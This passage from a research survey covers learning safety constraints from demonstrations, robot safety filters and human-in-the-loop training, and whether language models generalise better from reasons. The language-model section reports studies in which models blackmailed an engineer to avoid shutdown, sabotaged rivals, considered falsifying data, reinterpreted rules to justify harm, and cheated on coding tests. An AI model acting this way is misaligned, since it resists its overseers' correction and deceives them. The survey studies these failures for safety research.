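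The tube is often more useful than the failure set. A constraint that forbids only contact with the wall allows the car to be one metre away at 20 m/s, when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The learned tube already accounts for the stopping distance, so an agent has fewer policies to search through. The drawback is that this stopping distance is specific to the expert's car and road.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated vehicle that had to steer around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed it. They made an agile version and a less agile one with less than half the range of speed and steering adjustments. For each, they collected about 200 demonstrations from trained policies that knew where the obstacle was. They ran Kim and colleagues' constraint-learning algorithm on the demonstrations and separately computed the true tube from the equations of motion.

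The learned regions resembled the computed tubes. The clumsy vehicle's region extended well beyond the obstacle, while the agile vehicle's nearly matched the obstacle itself, because a vehicle that can turn or stop almost instantly has hardly any states from which a collision is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers, who mostly used agile simulated robots, thought they were recovering the failure set.

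*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) tests this special case with a system that can stop in any state, which makes the two sets identical. The algorithm located the obstacle correctly.

### From a dry road to ice

On ice, the same car might brake at only 2 m/s² and need 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A monitor that applies the brakes at the learned margin, 25 metres from the wall, would let the car hit the wall at about 17 m/s. The learned constraint was correct on the dry road, but nothing in the demonstrations shows that it depends on the tyres' grip.

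A policy retrained with RL on the ice under the learned constraint should do better. The constraint forbids being within 25 metres of the wall at 20 m/s, or within the corresponding distance at lower speeds, so the car has to start braking 100 metres away. The old margin therefore leads to the correct behaviour once the agent knows how the car responds on ice. But without an accurate model, the agent learns this by braking too late, so it has to be retrained in a simulator or on an empty track.

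Qadri and colleagues analyse this kind of retraining and find that the usual problem is too much caution. An agile vehicle that has to obey a constraint learned from a clumsy one's demonstrations will avoid states it could easily escape. For example, a car with good tyres would keep a 100-metre margin when 25 metres is enough. In a narrow space, the constraint might leave no permitted route. A constraint from a moderately agile vehicle can also make a clumsier one overcautious, because the clumsier vehicle has to keep its own distance from a region that already includes a margin. When the demonstrator is agile enough for the tube to match the failure set, the constraint transfers without extra caution.

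The survey by Liu and colleagues presents it as a benefit of learned constraints that they generalise across environments. Qadri and colleagues' result gives a reason to expect this only where the new vehicle and surface respond much like the old ones, or where designers correct for the difference.

One correction they propose is to collect demonstrations under several sets of dynamics, learn a constraint from each, and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. This removes the extra margin that comes from less agile vehicles, but the overlap can't be smaller than the tube of the most agile demonstrator. If the most agile car needs 25 metres to stop, a 25-metre margin remains. They also propose learning the constraint from features that don't depend on how the vehicle moves. They have not tested either correction.

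### Braking because the brake light is on

A policy can also predict the expert's actions accurately from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two cloned driving policies. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

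The wrong rule fits the recordings because braking lasts for more than one step. Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, and the driver brakes once for 50 steps in a row. The rule "brake if the light is already on" is wrong at the first braking step, when the light is still off, and at the step just after the braking ends. It is right at the other 998, so its accuracy is 99.8%. When the clone drives, however, the light comes on only if the clone has braked, and the clone brakes only if the light is on, so it never starts braking.

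de Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in Pong and other tasks by adding the expert's previous action to what the policy could see. In Pong, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. With the number visible, the clone predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than a clone without it, but it scored worse when it played. Testing on more expert recordings would therefore have favoured the worse policy.

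They found the same pattern in another group's results for a simulated car. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 compared with 269) and had more collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4), although the collision counts varied a lot. Information about the past is not always harmful, since Zeng and colleagues' robot policies did best when they received a long history.

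The proposed remedy trains one network to act under every possible assumption about which inputs matter. With 10 inputs, there are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 such assumptions. The algorithm then finds the states where the resulting policies disagree most, and the expert says what to do there. De Haan and colleagues report that this needs orders of magnitude fewer expert answers than DAgger. If no expert is available, the algorithm can run the candidate policies and compare the rewards they earn. For a car, some of those policies won't brake for pedestrians, so this method is suitable only for a simulator.

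Later work has found the same confusion with other kinds of human feedback. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which people judged which of two behaviours was better. The learned reward functions relied on the wrong features even with many comparisons. The same could happen to a safety classifier that learns from preferences or blocking decisions.

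*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that the practical remedies work only if the true cause of the expert's action is somewhere in the recorded observations. If a driver brakes because of a siren and the car records only images, no choice among the recorded inputs will recover the right rule.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

RL agents can learn the wrong rule even when the reward function is correct. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using the kind of CoinRun test that Trinh and colleagues later used. When the coin was no longer at the right-hand end of the level, the agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, but often ignored the coin.

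The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, so the reward correctly specified the goal, but nothing in the training levels required the agent to distinguish "get the coin" from "get to the end". Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin. This remedy takes little work if the designers know which two goals the agent might confuse. For the robot that learned in daylight, someone would have to think of darkness before recording the demonstrations.

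Trinh and colleagues found in 2024 that asking an expert is only a partial solution, because an agent with the wrong goal isn't necessarily uncertain. The agent can be confident about running to the right because that has always worked.

### Constraints that carry over to new tasks and objects

Learned constraints transfer better when the algorithm separates them from the task. In Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, the expert's behaviour reflects a total reward with two parts:

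$$r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{constraint}}$$

The algorithm infers the total reward from demonstrations, then finds the task reward that explains as much of the behaviour as possible and treats what remains as the constraint. Designers must choose which features the task reward may depend on, but they don't have to supply the reward itself. In the tray-carrying task, these features were the positions of the tray and the goal, so the algorithm had to treat anything the expert did to keep the object upright as part of the constraint.

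In a simulation, the expert carried a bar-shaped object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. Jang and colleagues learned a constraint from 32 demonstrations and used it to train policies for other objects. The policies' success rate reached 89.1% across 6,000 test settings, while the constraints from earlier methods worked much less well with new objects. In a separate test on simple reaching tasks, the other methods' constraints were strongly correlated with the task reward, so they penalised the robot partly for doing a different task. Jang and colleagues' constraint had almost no correlation with the reward, which may explain why it worked better with new objects.

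A real robot arm also learned to carry a T-shaped object after 16 demonstrations of carrying a bar. This is encouraging because the constraint carried over to an object that balances differently. But the policies had to train again under the constraint, and the setup included a motor that put the object back on the tray after it fell. The experts were policies trained with handwritten constraints, so these tests don't include the inconsistencies of human demonstrators.

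Demonstrations of several tasks can also remove wrong rules, such as those that put nonexistent walls in Kim and colleagues' maze. In the 40-square room, a second task that takes the expert across five new squares reduces the number of rules that fit from 32,768 to 1,024, but only by showing that those five squares are safe. The remaining ten squares might all be dangerous, or the expert might have had no reason to visit them. Kim and colleagues used the same maze throughout, so their experiment tested new tasks but not new places.

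### Safety filters that follow written instructions

A safety filter overrides a policy's actions when they are likely to lead to failure. Most filters enforce one fixed constraint, but in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (August 2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai worked with simulated robot arms and trained filters that enforce whichever constraint a user writes, such as "avoid the milk box" or "grasp the red cube".

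The filter estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. If $h(s)$ is the present margin, negative once the robot has failed, and $f(s,a)$ is the next state, this value satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\{h(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a))\}$$

A negative $V$ means that failure has happened or is inevitable, so the filter learns a version of the backward reachable tube for each instruction. When a proposed action scores too low, the filter samples alternatives and chooses the closest one it estimates to be safe.

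In one test, a robot had to stack three coloured blocks in a given order. Its ordinary controller always reached for the nearest block, and the researchers placed a wrong block nearest at the start. They measured order-correctness, the share of runs in which the robot grasped at least one block and every block it grasped was the right one at that stage, whether or not it finished the stack. The controller scored 0% alone and 80% with the filter, which worked from camera images.

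The score was 82% with colours that the filter had never seen in training. It fell to 72% when the shapes were new as well, with cylinders replacing some cubes. If these tests used 50 scenes each, as the main tests did, that drop amounts to five runs and could partly be chance. The share of completed stacks also fell, from 42% to 28%. With four blocks, new colours alone lowered order-correctness from 64% to 44%.

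The three-block test also shows that the filter used shape to some extent, not only colour. Every block in training was a cube, so colour alone was enough to find the right one. But when a cube and a cylinder had the same colour, the filter still scored 62%. Tabbara and colleagues built it on a vision-language model that had probably seen many shapes in its earlier training, which may be why the filter could use shape even though the cube-only training never required it.

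Transfer was worse when the instruction was to avoid an object. The researchers put two objects in each scene, named one as forbidden, and steered the robot towards each in turn. A good filter should prevent contact with the forbidden object and allow contact with the other.

| Task and object | Objects seen in training | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block: touched the forbidden object | 26% | 52% |
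| Picking up a block: touched the permitted object | 74% | 60% |
| Wiping a table: touched the forbidden object | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping a table: touched the permitted object | 56% | 70% |

In the picking task, the filter hardly distinguished the two unseen objects. A 52% collision rate is far too high for anything fragile or dangerous, and even the 26% rate with familiar objects would be unacceptable around people.

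These results are also only indirect evidence about learning from safe examples, because the filters didn't have to infer what counted as failure. The simulator computed $h$ from the exact positions of the robot and the objects. For the milk box, $h$ was the distance to the box minus a minimum permitted distance. The filters therefore received correct labels for both safe and unsafe states, which is much more information than an expert's safe demonstrations provide.

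A real kitchen has no such simulator, and many failures, such as a spill or an unstable stack, can't be measured as a distance. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models as a substitute source of labels, using 250 images of failures and 250 of safe states. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 95% of the safe images correctly but recognised only 56% of the failures. Several others labelled nearly every image safe. A filter trained on such labels would accept many failures, so for now it needs a person or a precise measurement to identify them.

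## Do language models generalise better from safe examples or from reasons?

Fifty runs along the far wall don't show a robot which rule to follow, but a person could give the rule and the reason for it in one sentence: "Keep off the stairs, because you would fall." Few of the robots described so far could use that sentence. The closest example was the racing car whose evaluators marked which clips were unsafe. Language models can learn from explanations, so researchers can give one model only examples of good behaviour, give another the reasons as well, and compare how the two behave in situations that neither has seen.

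In pretraining, a developer trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model on example answers. This is behaviour cloning, with the conversation so far as the state and the next token as the action. In the RL stage that usually follows, the model writes its own answers and a grader, often another model, scores them. Millions of people ask the finished model about things that no example covered, so generalisation matters at least as much as it does for a robot.

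In the main studies, language models wrote both the examples and the explanations. The results therefore provide evidence about how well a learner generalises from examples, but almost none about the skill of human experts.

### Declining to blackmail, with and without an explanation

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him.

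*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training sets using this test and two others, on sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before this fine-tuning, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful act 22% of the time on average. The researchers had Claude generate dilemmas with the same structure and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to do harm. The rate fell only to 15%, although these examples closely resembled the test.

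They then generated new answers under an extra instruction. In the best version, they told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model saw only the resulting answers. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

The assistant refuses just as firmly in both sets. In a transcript from the first, it inspects boat propellers and could sabotage a system competing for its job. It lists the rival's faults at length and rejects sabotage in one sentence. In a transcript from the second, it could alter the performance data that will decide its future. It reasons that this would be falsification, that the measure is nevertheless unfair, and that it should document the problem and raise it through proper channels. Repeating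 some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

Training on dilemmas this close to the test can stop the tested misbehaviour without reducing other kinds. Kutasov and colleagues report that it did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out measures, in which an automated auditor tests the model in many other kinds of situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

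### Advice, documents and stories

A less obvious training set, in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, worked better. In one conversation, a user who protects a power grid from hackers asks how much of the network automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, explains why the decision belongs to the people who run the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

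Training on three million tokens of this advice lowered the rate of harmful acts to about 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of the dilemmas with reasons. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour in an older version of the automated audit. Because the advice looks little like the test, these results are better evidence of generalisation than a low score after training on the test itself.

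In the final step of producing each piece of advice, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's public statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and revised the answer to fit. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Without an earlier step, which polished the users' questions, the rate rose only to 2%. The unrevised answers were also ethical advice, written under an instruction to follow the constitution. They presumably contained reasons too, so evidently the reasons have to be good to change the model's behaviour.

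Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching values without conversations. They trained models on invented blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and on stories about admirable AIs, then fine-tuned them on ordinary chat data. The stories weren't about blackmail. Many described everyday difficult conversations and narrated what the AI was thinking. A large, carefully made collection of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The starting point is higher than 22% because this is the blackmail test alone, on models with only generic fine-tuning.)

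Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether later RL would erase the benefit. They took four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on the documents, and put each through RL that rewarded harmless behaviour. The three versions trained on the documents kept their lead. However, this RL encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, and the researchers do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

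### Explaining the values first

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) held the examples fixed and varied only the explanation. They generated documents that discuss a model spec, a developer's description of how it wants its model to behave, and trained models on these documents between pretraining and fine-tuning.

In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of a small model on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. They had already trained the first copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the two copies had different values. The first favoured cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions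 on political questions.

According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*, a news report on the study, the documents had to explicitly present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention both.

Li and colleagues then studied dilemmas in which an AI agent learns that it will be replaced. Their spec covered why fear of being shut down distorts judgement, why a model should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means, and how Buddhist ideas about impermanence might help it accept replacement. Each example was a short conversation with one question and one answer. The table gives the average rate of harmful acts for two open models.

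| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and examples together worked far better than training on either alone. But when Li and colleagues raised the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3 trained on examples with written reasoning did as well as Qwen3 trained on documents and examples. Both results were then near zero, so the test was too easy to separate them. The documents made a large difference for a developer with few examples. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many examples to reach the same result.

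Li and colleagues also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added explanations of the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules of the same total length as the explanations. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful acts, but explanations were better at preventing what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. For example, a model might argue that deleting it would be irreversible, and that its rules tell it to prevent irreversible actions. In Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% with the rules alone to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

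### Information, quality or character

Reasons may work simply because they carry information that the examples lack. Let $D$ be the cheese conversations, $A$ a preference for affordable things and $B$ a preference for American ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both values predict the same cheeses, the first fraction on the right is 1 however many conversations there are. The examples then don't change the odds, and only other information, such as the documents, can. A language model doesn't literally do this calculation, but the cheese experiment came out as the calculation predicts. On this account, any extra information that separates the candidate rules should help, whether or not it is a reason, and the detailed subrules did help.

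Data quality may also explain the difference. The answers that voiced reasons were also more careful, and the rewriting step could have improved them in many ways besides their reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues got some improvement without any reasons, by making their RL conversations more varied. When they added longer instructions and descriptions of tools the task didn't need, the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster.

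The training may instead change what kind of character the model takes the assistant to be. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model in an unfamiliar dilemma treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts the way AIs in fiction often do. In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The success of stories unrelated to blackmail also fits this explanation.

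One large experiment counts against the idea that documents about AIs work by supplying a role model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and explain why, a second on as many documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through RL on reasoning and coding. On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the documents about well-behaved AIs had the better influence. But when the models worked as agents, the three were indistinguishable on average, and in most of the chat tests the documents about badly behaved AIs did as much good as the others, when as role models they should have done harm. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made misbehaviour more salient.

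The two companies' results conflict less sharply than they seem to. OpenAI's documents were about fictional AIs in general rather than the values of the model being trained, and OpenAI didn't follow them with examples of good behaviour. Li and colleagues likewise found that documents had much less effect without examples.

### Replications, and later training that pulls the other way

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) independently checked the original result. When the fine-tuning data contained no bad examples, Qwen2.5 had a misbehaviour rate of only 6% after training on both documents and examples. Replacing 2% of the good examples with ones that broke the spec raised the rate to 31%, and replacing 20% raised it to 67%. At every level the documents still helped compared with fine-tuning alone, but teaching the reasons gave much less protection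 than the original study had suggested.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found almost no benefit from reasons. The study trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules, including to avoid harm and never to cheat on a test. The first constitution gave no reasons, the second told the model to obey the rules because they were assigned to it, and the third derived them from a commitment to American interests. Training used documents, examples and RL. On dilemmas about blackmail and similar acts, the model trained on the American reasons behaved about as badly as the original model, and the other two behaved slightly worse.

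Next, they rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, RL rewarded helpful answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the versions with constitutions to 60%. After 120 steps the difference had nearly disappeared, and the three constitutions did about equally well.

The constitutions did change how the models explained their answers. The trained models argued that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same RL, did this before 34% of its harmful answers. The version with reasons made such arguments as often as the other trained versions, which contradicts Li and colleagues' finding on policy misuse.

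This is the most direct comparison of reasons with bare rules under hostile training, but it covers only one model and one training run per constitution. The reasons were also poor. The model was supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which is an indirect reason not to help one person make a weapon. Reasons that mention the victim might be harder to argue away, but nobody has tested them against this kind of RL.

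A model can also state a reason that has little influence on what it learns next. RL that rewards cheating on coding tasks can make a model misbehave more widely, for example by framing a colleague for misconduct. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case keeps the misbehaviour from spreading, though the model still learns to cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to get the same effect in advance, with 56,000 documents explaining that such cheating is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws.

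After it learned to cheat, the model trained on these documents misbehaved more widely than a model that had never seen them, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across repeated runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The documents had seemed to work, since the model spoke well of cheating and defended that view in debate. Other documents, which tied cheating to particular ethical opinions, did have the intended effect, and models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. Cheese preferences have few fixed associations, so the cheese experiment may have been an unusually easy case.

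### OpenAI's results and its revised Model Spec

Good behaviour can also spread without an explicit constitution. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of RL for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for well-being into a model's ordinary training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved its results on tests of deception and cheating, and harmful fine-tuning afterwards did less damage than usual.

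This is a point against the view that a model has to learn reasons from documents, but it doesn't show that example answers are enough, because in RL the model also learns from its bad answers. When Jagadeesh and colleagues published their results in June 2026, no one had directly compared the two companies' methods.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards teaching reasons. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It did so because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the reorganisation aims to explain why the model should act as it does.

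OpenAI is also exploring new ways to train models on these values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company will share the results later and that its models don't yet fully reflect the document. The revision is therefore evidence of what OpenAI hopes will generalise, but not yet evidence that it does. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the approach has changed much. He contrasts the five values, which he reads as rules of action, with the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution, and thinks the gap between the two documents may have widened.

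## How much expert time is needed, and how reliable is the expert?

A language model can need far fewer examples of a rule if it is given the reasons for it. A Blocker learns only from examples, and a person has to supply all of them. Most projects can't use a safety rule that takes years of somebody's time to teach. In 2017 Saunders and colleagues gave a simple formula for the time required.

### The price of a catastrophe

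The time a supervisor must spend is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the person takes to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations that go by for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs in its training data. In Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

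$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

Few examples were needed because the forbidden zone was simple. They also came quickly, about one every two minutes, because the untrained agent kept moving towards the zone.

After about 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to stay away, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If supervision had started with an agent like that, perhaps one already trained on a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break, at 22 hours per example.

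Collecting the Blocker's training data therefore takes more expert time when the agent is safer. This is a drawback of starting from a safe policy, which is otherwise good practice. A robot cloned from a careful expert rarely approaches the stairs, so the human supervisor has little chance to mark them as dangerous. The Blocker will then have few examples of that danger to learn from before RL changes the robot's behavior. Agents that learn faster can cause the same problem.

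Catastrophes can also be rare because they are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player can die by walking off a ledge, and algorithms from 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to oversee this. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, which they treat as the limit of human speed, the work would take about 350 eight-hour days. At the pace of the Pong supervisors, it would take more than ten working years.

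"Trial without Error" suggests using an agent that seeks out catastrophes, which lowers $\rho$, the number of observations per catastrophe. That works well in a simulator, but on a real staircase every extra attempt gives the supervisor another chance to miss a catastrophe. The paper also suggests letting the supervisor rest while the agent is far from danger or in familiar territory. The software that calls the supervisor back must then never overlook a new kind of catastrophe, and the detectors that researchers later tested in the video game CoinRun were nowhere near that reliable.

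Another option is to get more information from each answer, as DROPJ does by collecting justifications. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022) report in *How to train your agent* that an earlier system that also used justifications learned significantly more safely with no more interactions per user.

### Robot arms that learn in an hour or two

The biggest change since 2017 is that agents need much less experience. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains real robot arms from camera images. The operator first spends about five minutes collecting images of success and failure to train a classifier that provides the reward, then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then trains by RL while the operator watches and uses a 3D mouse to take over when the arm gets stuck or heads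 for a state it can't get out of. The algorithm reuses old data heavily, and half of every training batch comes from the human's demonstrations and corrections.

Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks, including plugging in a memory card, assembling shelves and fitting a car dashboard with two arms. Threading a timing belt over pulleys took six hours. The trained policies succeeded in every test on every task, while behaviour cloning with the same amount of human data succeeded 29% of the time on the memory card and 2% on the belt.

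The operator had to watch throughout, so the whole session counts as expert time, not only the minutes at the controls. The operator intervened often at first and less often later. One task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, was unsuitable for live correction, so the researchers relied on 30 demonstrations instead.

The operator mostly sped up learning and did less to prevent harm. Some takeovers kept the arm out of states it could not recover from, but much of the protection against random exploratory movements came from a low-level controller designed to make contact safe. The main results are success rates and speeds, not collision counts. The computer that the robot assembled started up afterwards, which is indirect evidence that the parts had survived.

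The contrast between HIL-SERL's two hours and the 110 days in Pong therefore doesn't show that the labelling problem has gone away. The HIL-SERL operator teaches one skill at one workbench and can stop once the arm performs it reliably, whereas a Blocker's supervisor has to wait until every kind of danger has occurred often enough for the Blocker to learn from it.

Later systems have reduced the operator's work further. PACT, the method in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), needed an average of 63.0 minutes of training across five tasks, compared with 80.7 for HIL-SERL. On the hardest, an assembly task, it reached 62.5% success in 122 minutes, while HIL-SERL reached 10% in 140. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the human controlled a smaller share of training than with HIL-SERL on two peg-in-hole tasks, though the harder task still needed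 help for longer than the easier one.

### One demonstration in place of an operator

AutoSERL, published in July 2026, does without live corrections. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, record a single demonstration and turn it into a set of automatic interventions:

1. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, software guides it back, but only to a point that lies ahead.
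2. If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, software moves it to a safe recovery point and replays part of the demonstration.
3. Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, software switches them all off.

The table gives the training time in minutes that each method needed to succeed in 50 tests out of 50.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
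| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

A person still has to choose the recovery points and mark each success. The objects in these tests also started in the same place every time. When Liu and colleagues varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm, they kept the interventions on throughout training.

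AutoSERL offers some protection because the demonstrator keeps clear of obstacles and the software pulls the arm back towards the demonstrator's path. That protection ends when the interventions stop. RL can then remove the expert's detours, including cautious ones, as it can after behaviour cloning. In one test, the demonstration took 99 steps and the trained policy took 54.

### Software that takes over the supervisor's job

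The UniIntervene project tries to automate the decision to step in. The June 2026 version, which Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *UniIntervene*, estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task, as a value $V_t$ between 0 and 1. It then adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate $\epsilon$:

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^i\,\big[\epsilon - \Delta V_{t-i}\big]$$

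$\Delta V$ is the change in value over one step, $K$ is the number of recent steps considered, and $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. If the robot is at $V = 0.3$, the expected rate is 0.02, and the robot makes no progress for ten steps, the score is $0.7 \times 10 \times 0.02 = 0.14$, ignoring $\gamma_r$. When the score is high enough, the software looks up a similar situation from past intervention episodes, picks a promising state the robot reached afterwards, and steers the robot towards it.

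This score detects when a robot is stuck, but not necessarily when it is in danger. A robot on the direct route past the stairs gets closer to the door with every step, so its estimated value keeps rising and the score stays low, unless the value model has learned from earlier falls. Deng and colleagues argue that the main burden of human supervision in robot training comes from slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure, though they say people remain important for rare or unsafe failures.

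The October version, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), trains a scheduler to choose among the RL policy, a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, and CodePolicy, a program that combines scripted movements such as opening the gripper and trying again. Occasionally the scheduler runs the RL policy unaided to test how good it has become. On a ring-moving task, the RL policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% over training.

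Each version was tested on five tasks with a real robot arm, and three of the tasks were the same for all versions. The table shows the average success rate after training and the share of training steps under human control.

| Method | Success, June | Human control, June | Success, October | Human control, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | – | – | 73.7% | 14.3% |
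| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | – | – | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL did worse here than in its own tests. In one attempt the gripper closed without grasping the ring, and the software guided the arm back to the demonstrated path without it. Liu and colleagues had warned that a single demonstration is not enough for tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

The HIL-SERL figures also vary between studies. In the whiteboard-wiping task, the operator controlled 30.5% of steps in the June study and 63.1% in the October one, although both studies came from the same university and used the same model of arm. UniIntervene's rate was 10.9% both times. How much a person intervenes evidently depends on more than the algorithm, so percentage reductions against HIL-SERL are only a rough guide.

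With UniIntervene++, the RL policy still received help from people or software on 56% of steps, and nearly all of that help came from software. When Lin and colleagues removed the CodePolicy program, success fell to zero on both tasks where they tried it. The intervention rate doesn't include any work that went into preparing CodePolicy.

Of all these systems, UniIntervene++ comes closest to using the person purely for safety. Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as an override, and people used it mainly early on, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. On the ring task, which took 131 minutes, the human was in control for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds, but the override only works if someone is ready to use it throughout.

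### What people do when they take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, November 2026) examined the interventions themselves. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 training runs. The study judged every action using value estimates from a strong reference policy trained for each task.

People tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. The value of its latest action was nearly the same whether or not they stepped in. A model based on stalled progress predicted interventions better than one based on bad actions, but still poorly. It predicted 61% of the interventions that happened, and only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted took place.

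This finding may not apply to people told to prevent accidents, because the participants were asked to intervene when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. Still, robot researchers commonly use interventions in this way, and a Blocker trained on them could learn to stop a robot that is moving slowly and allow one that is moving quickly towards the stairs.

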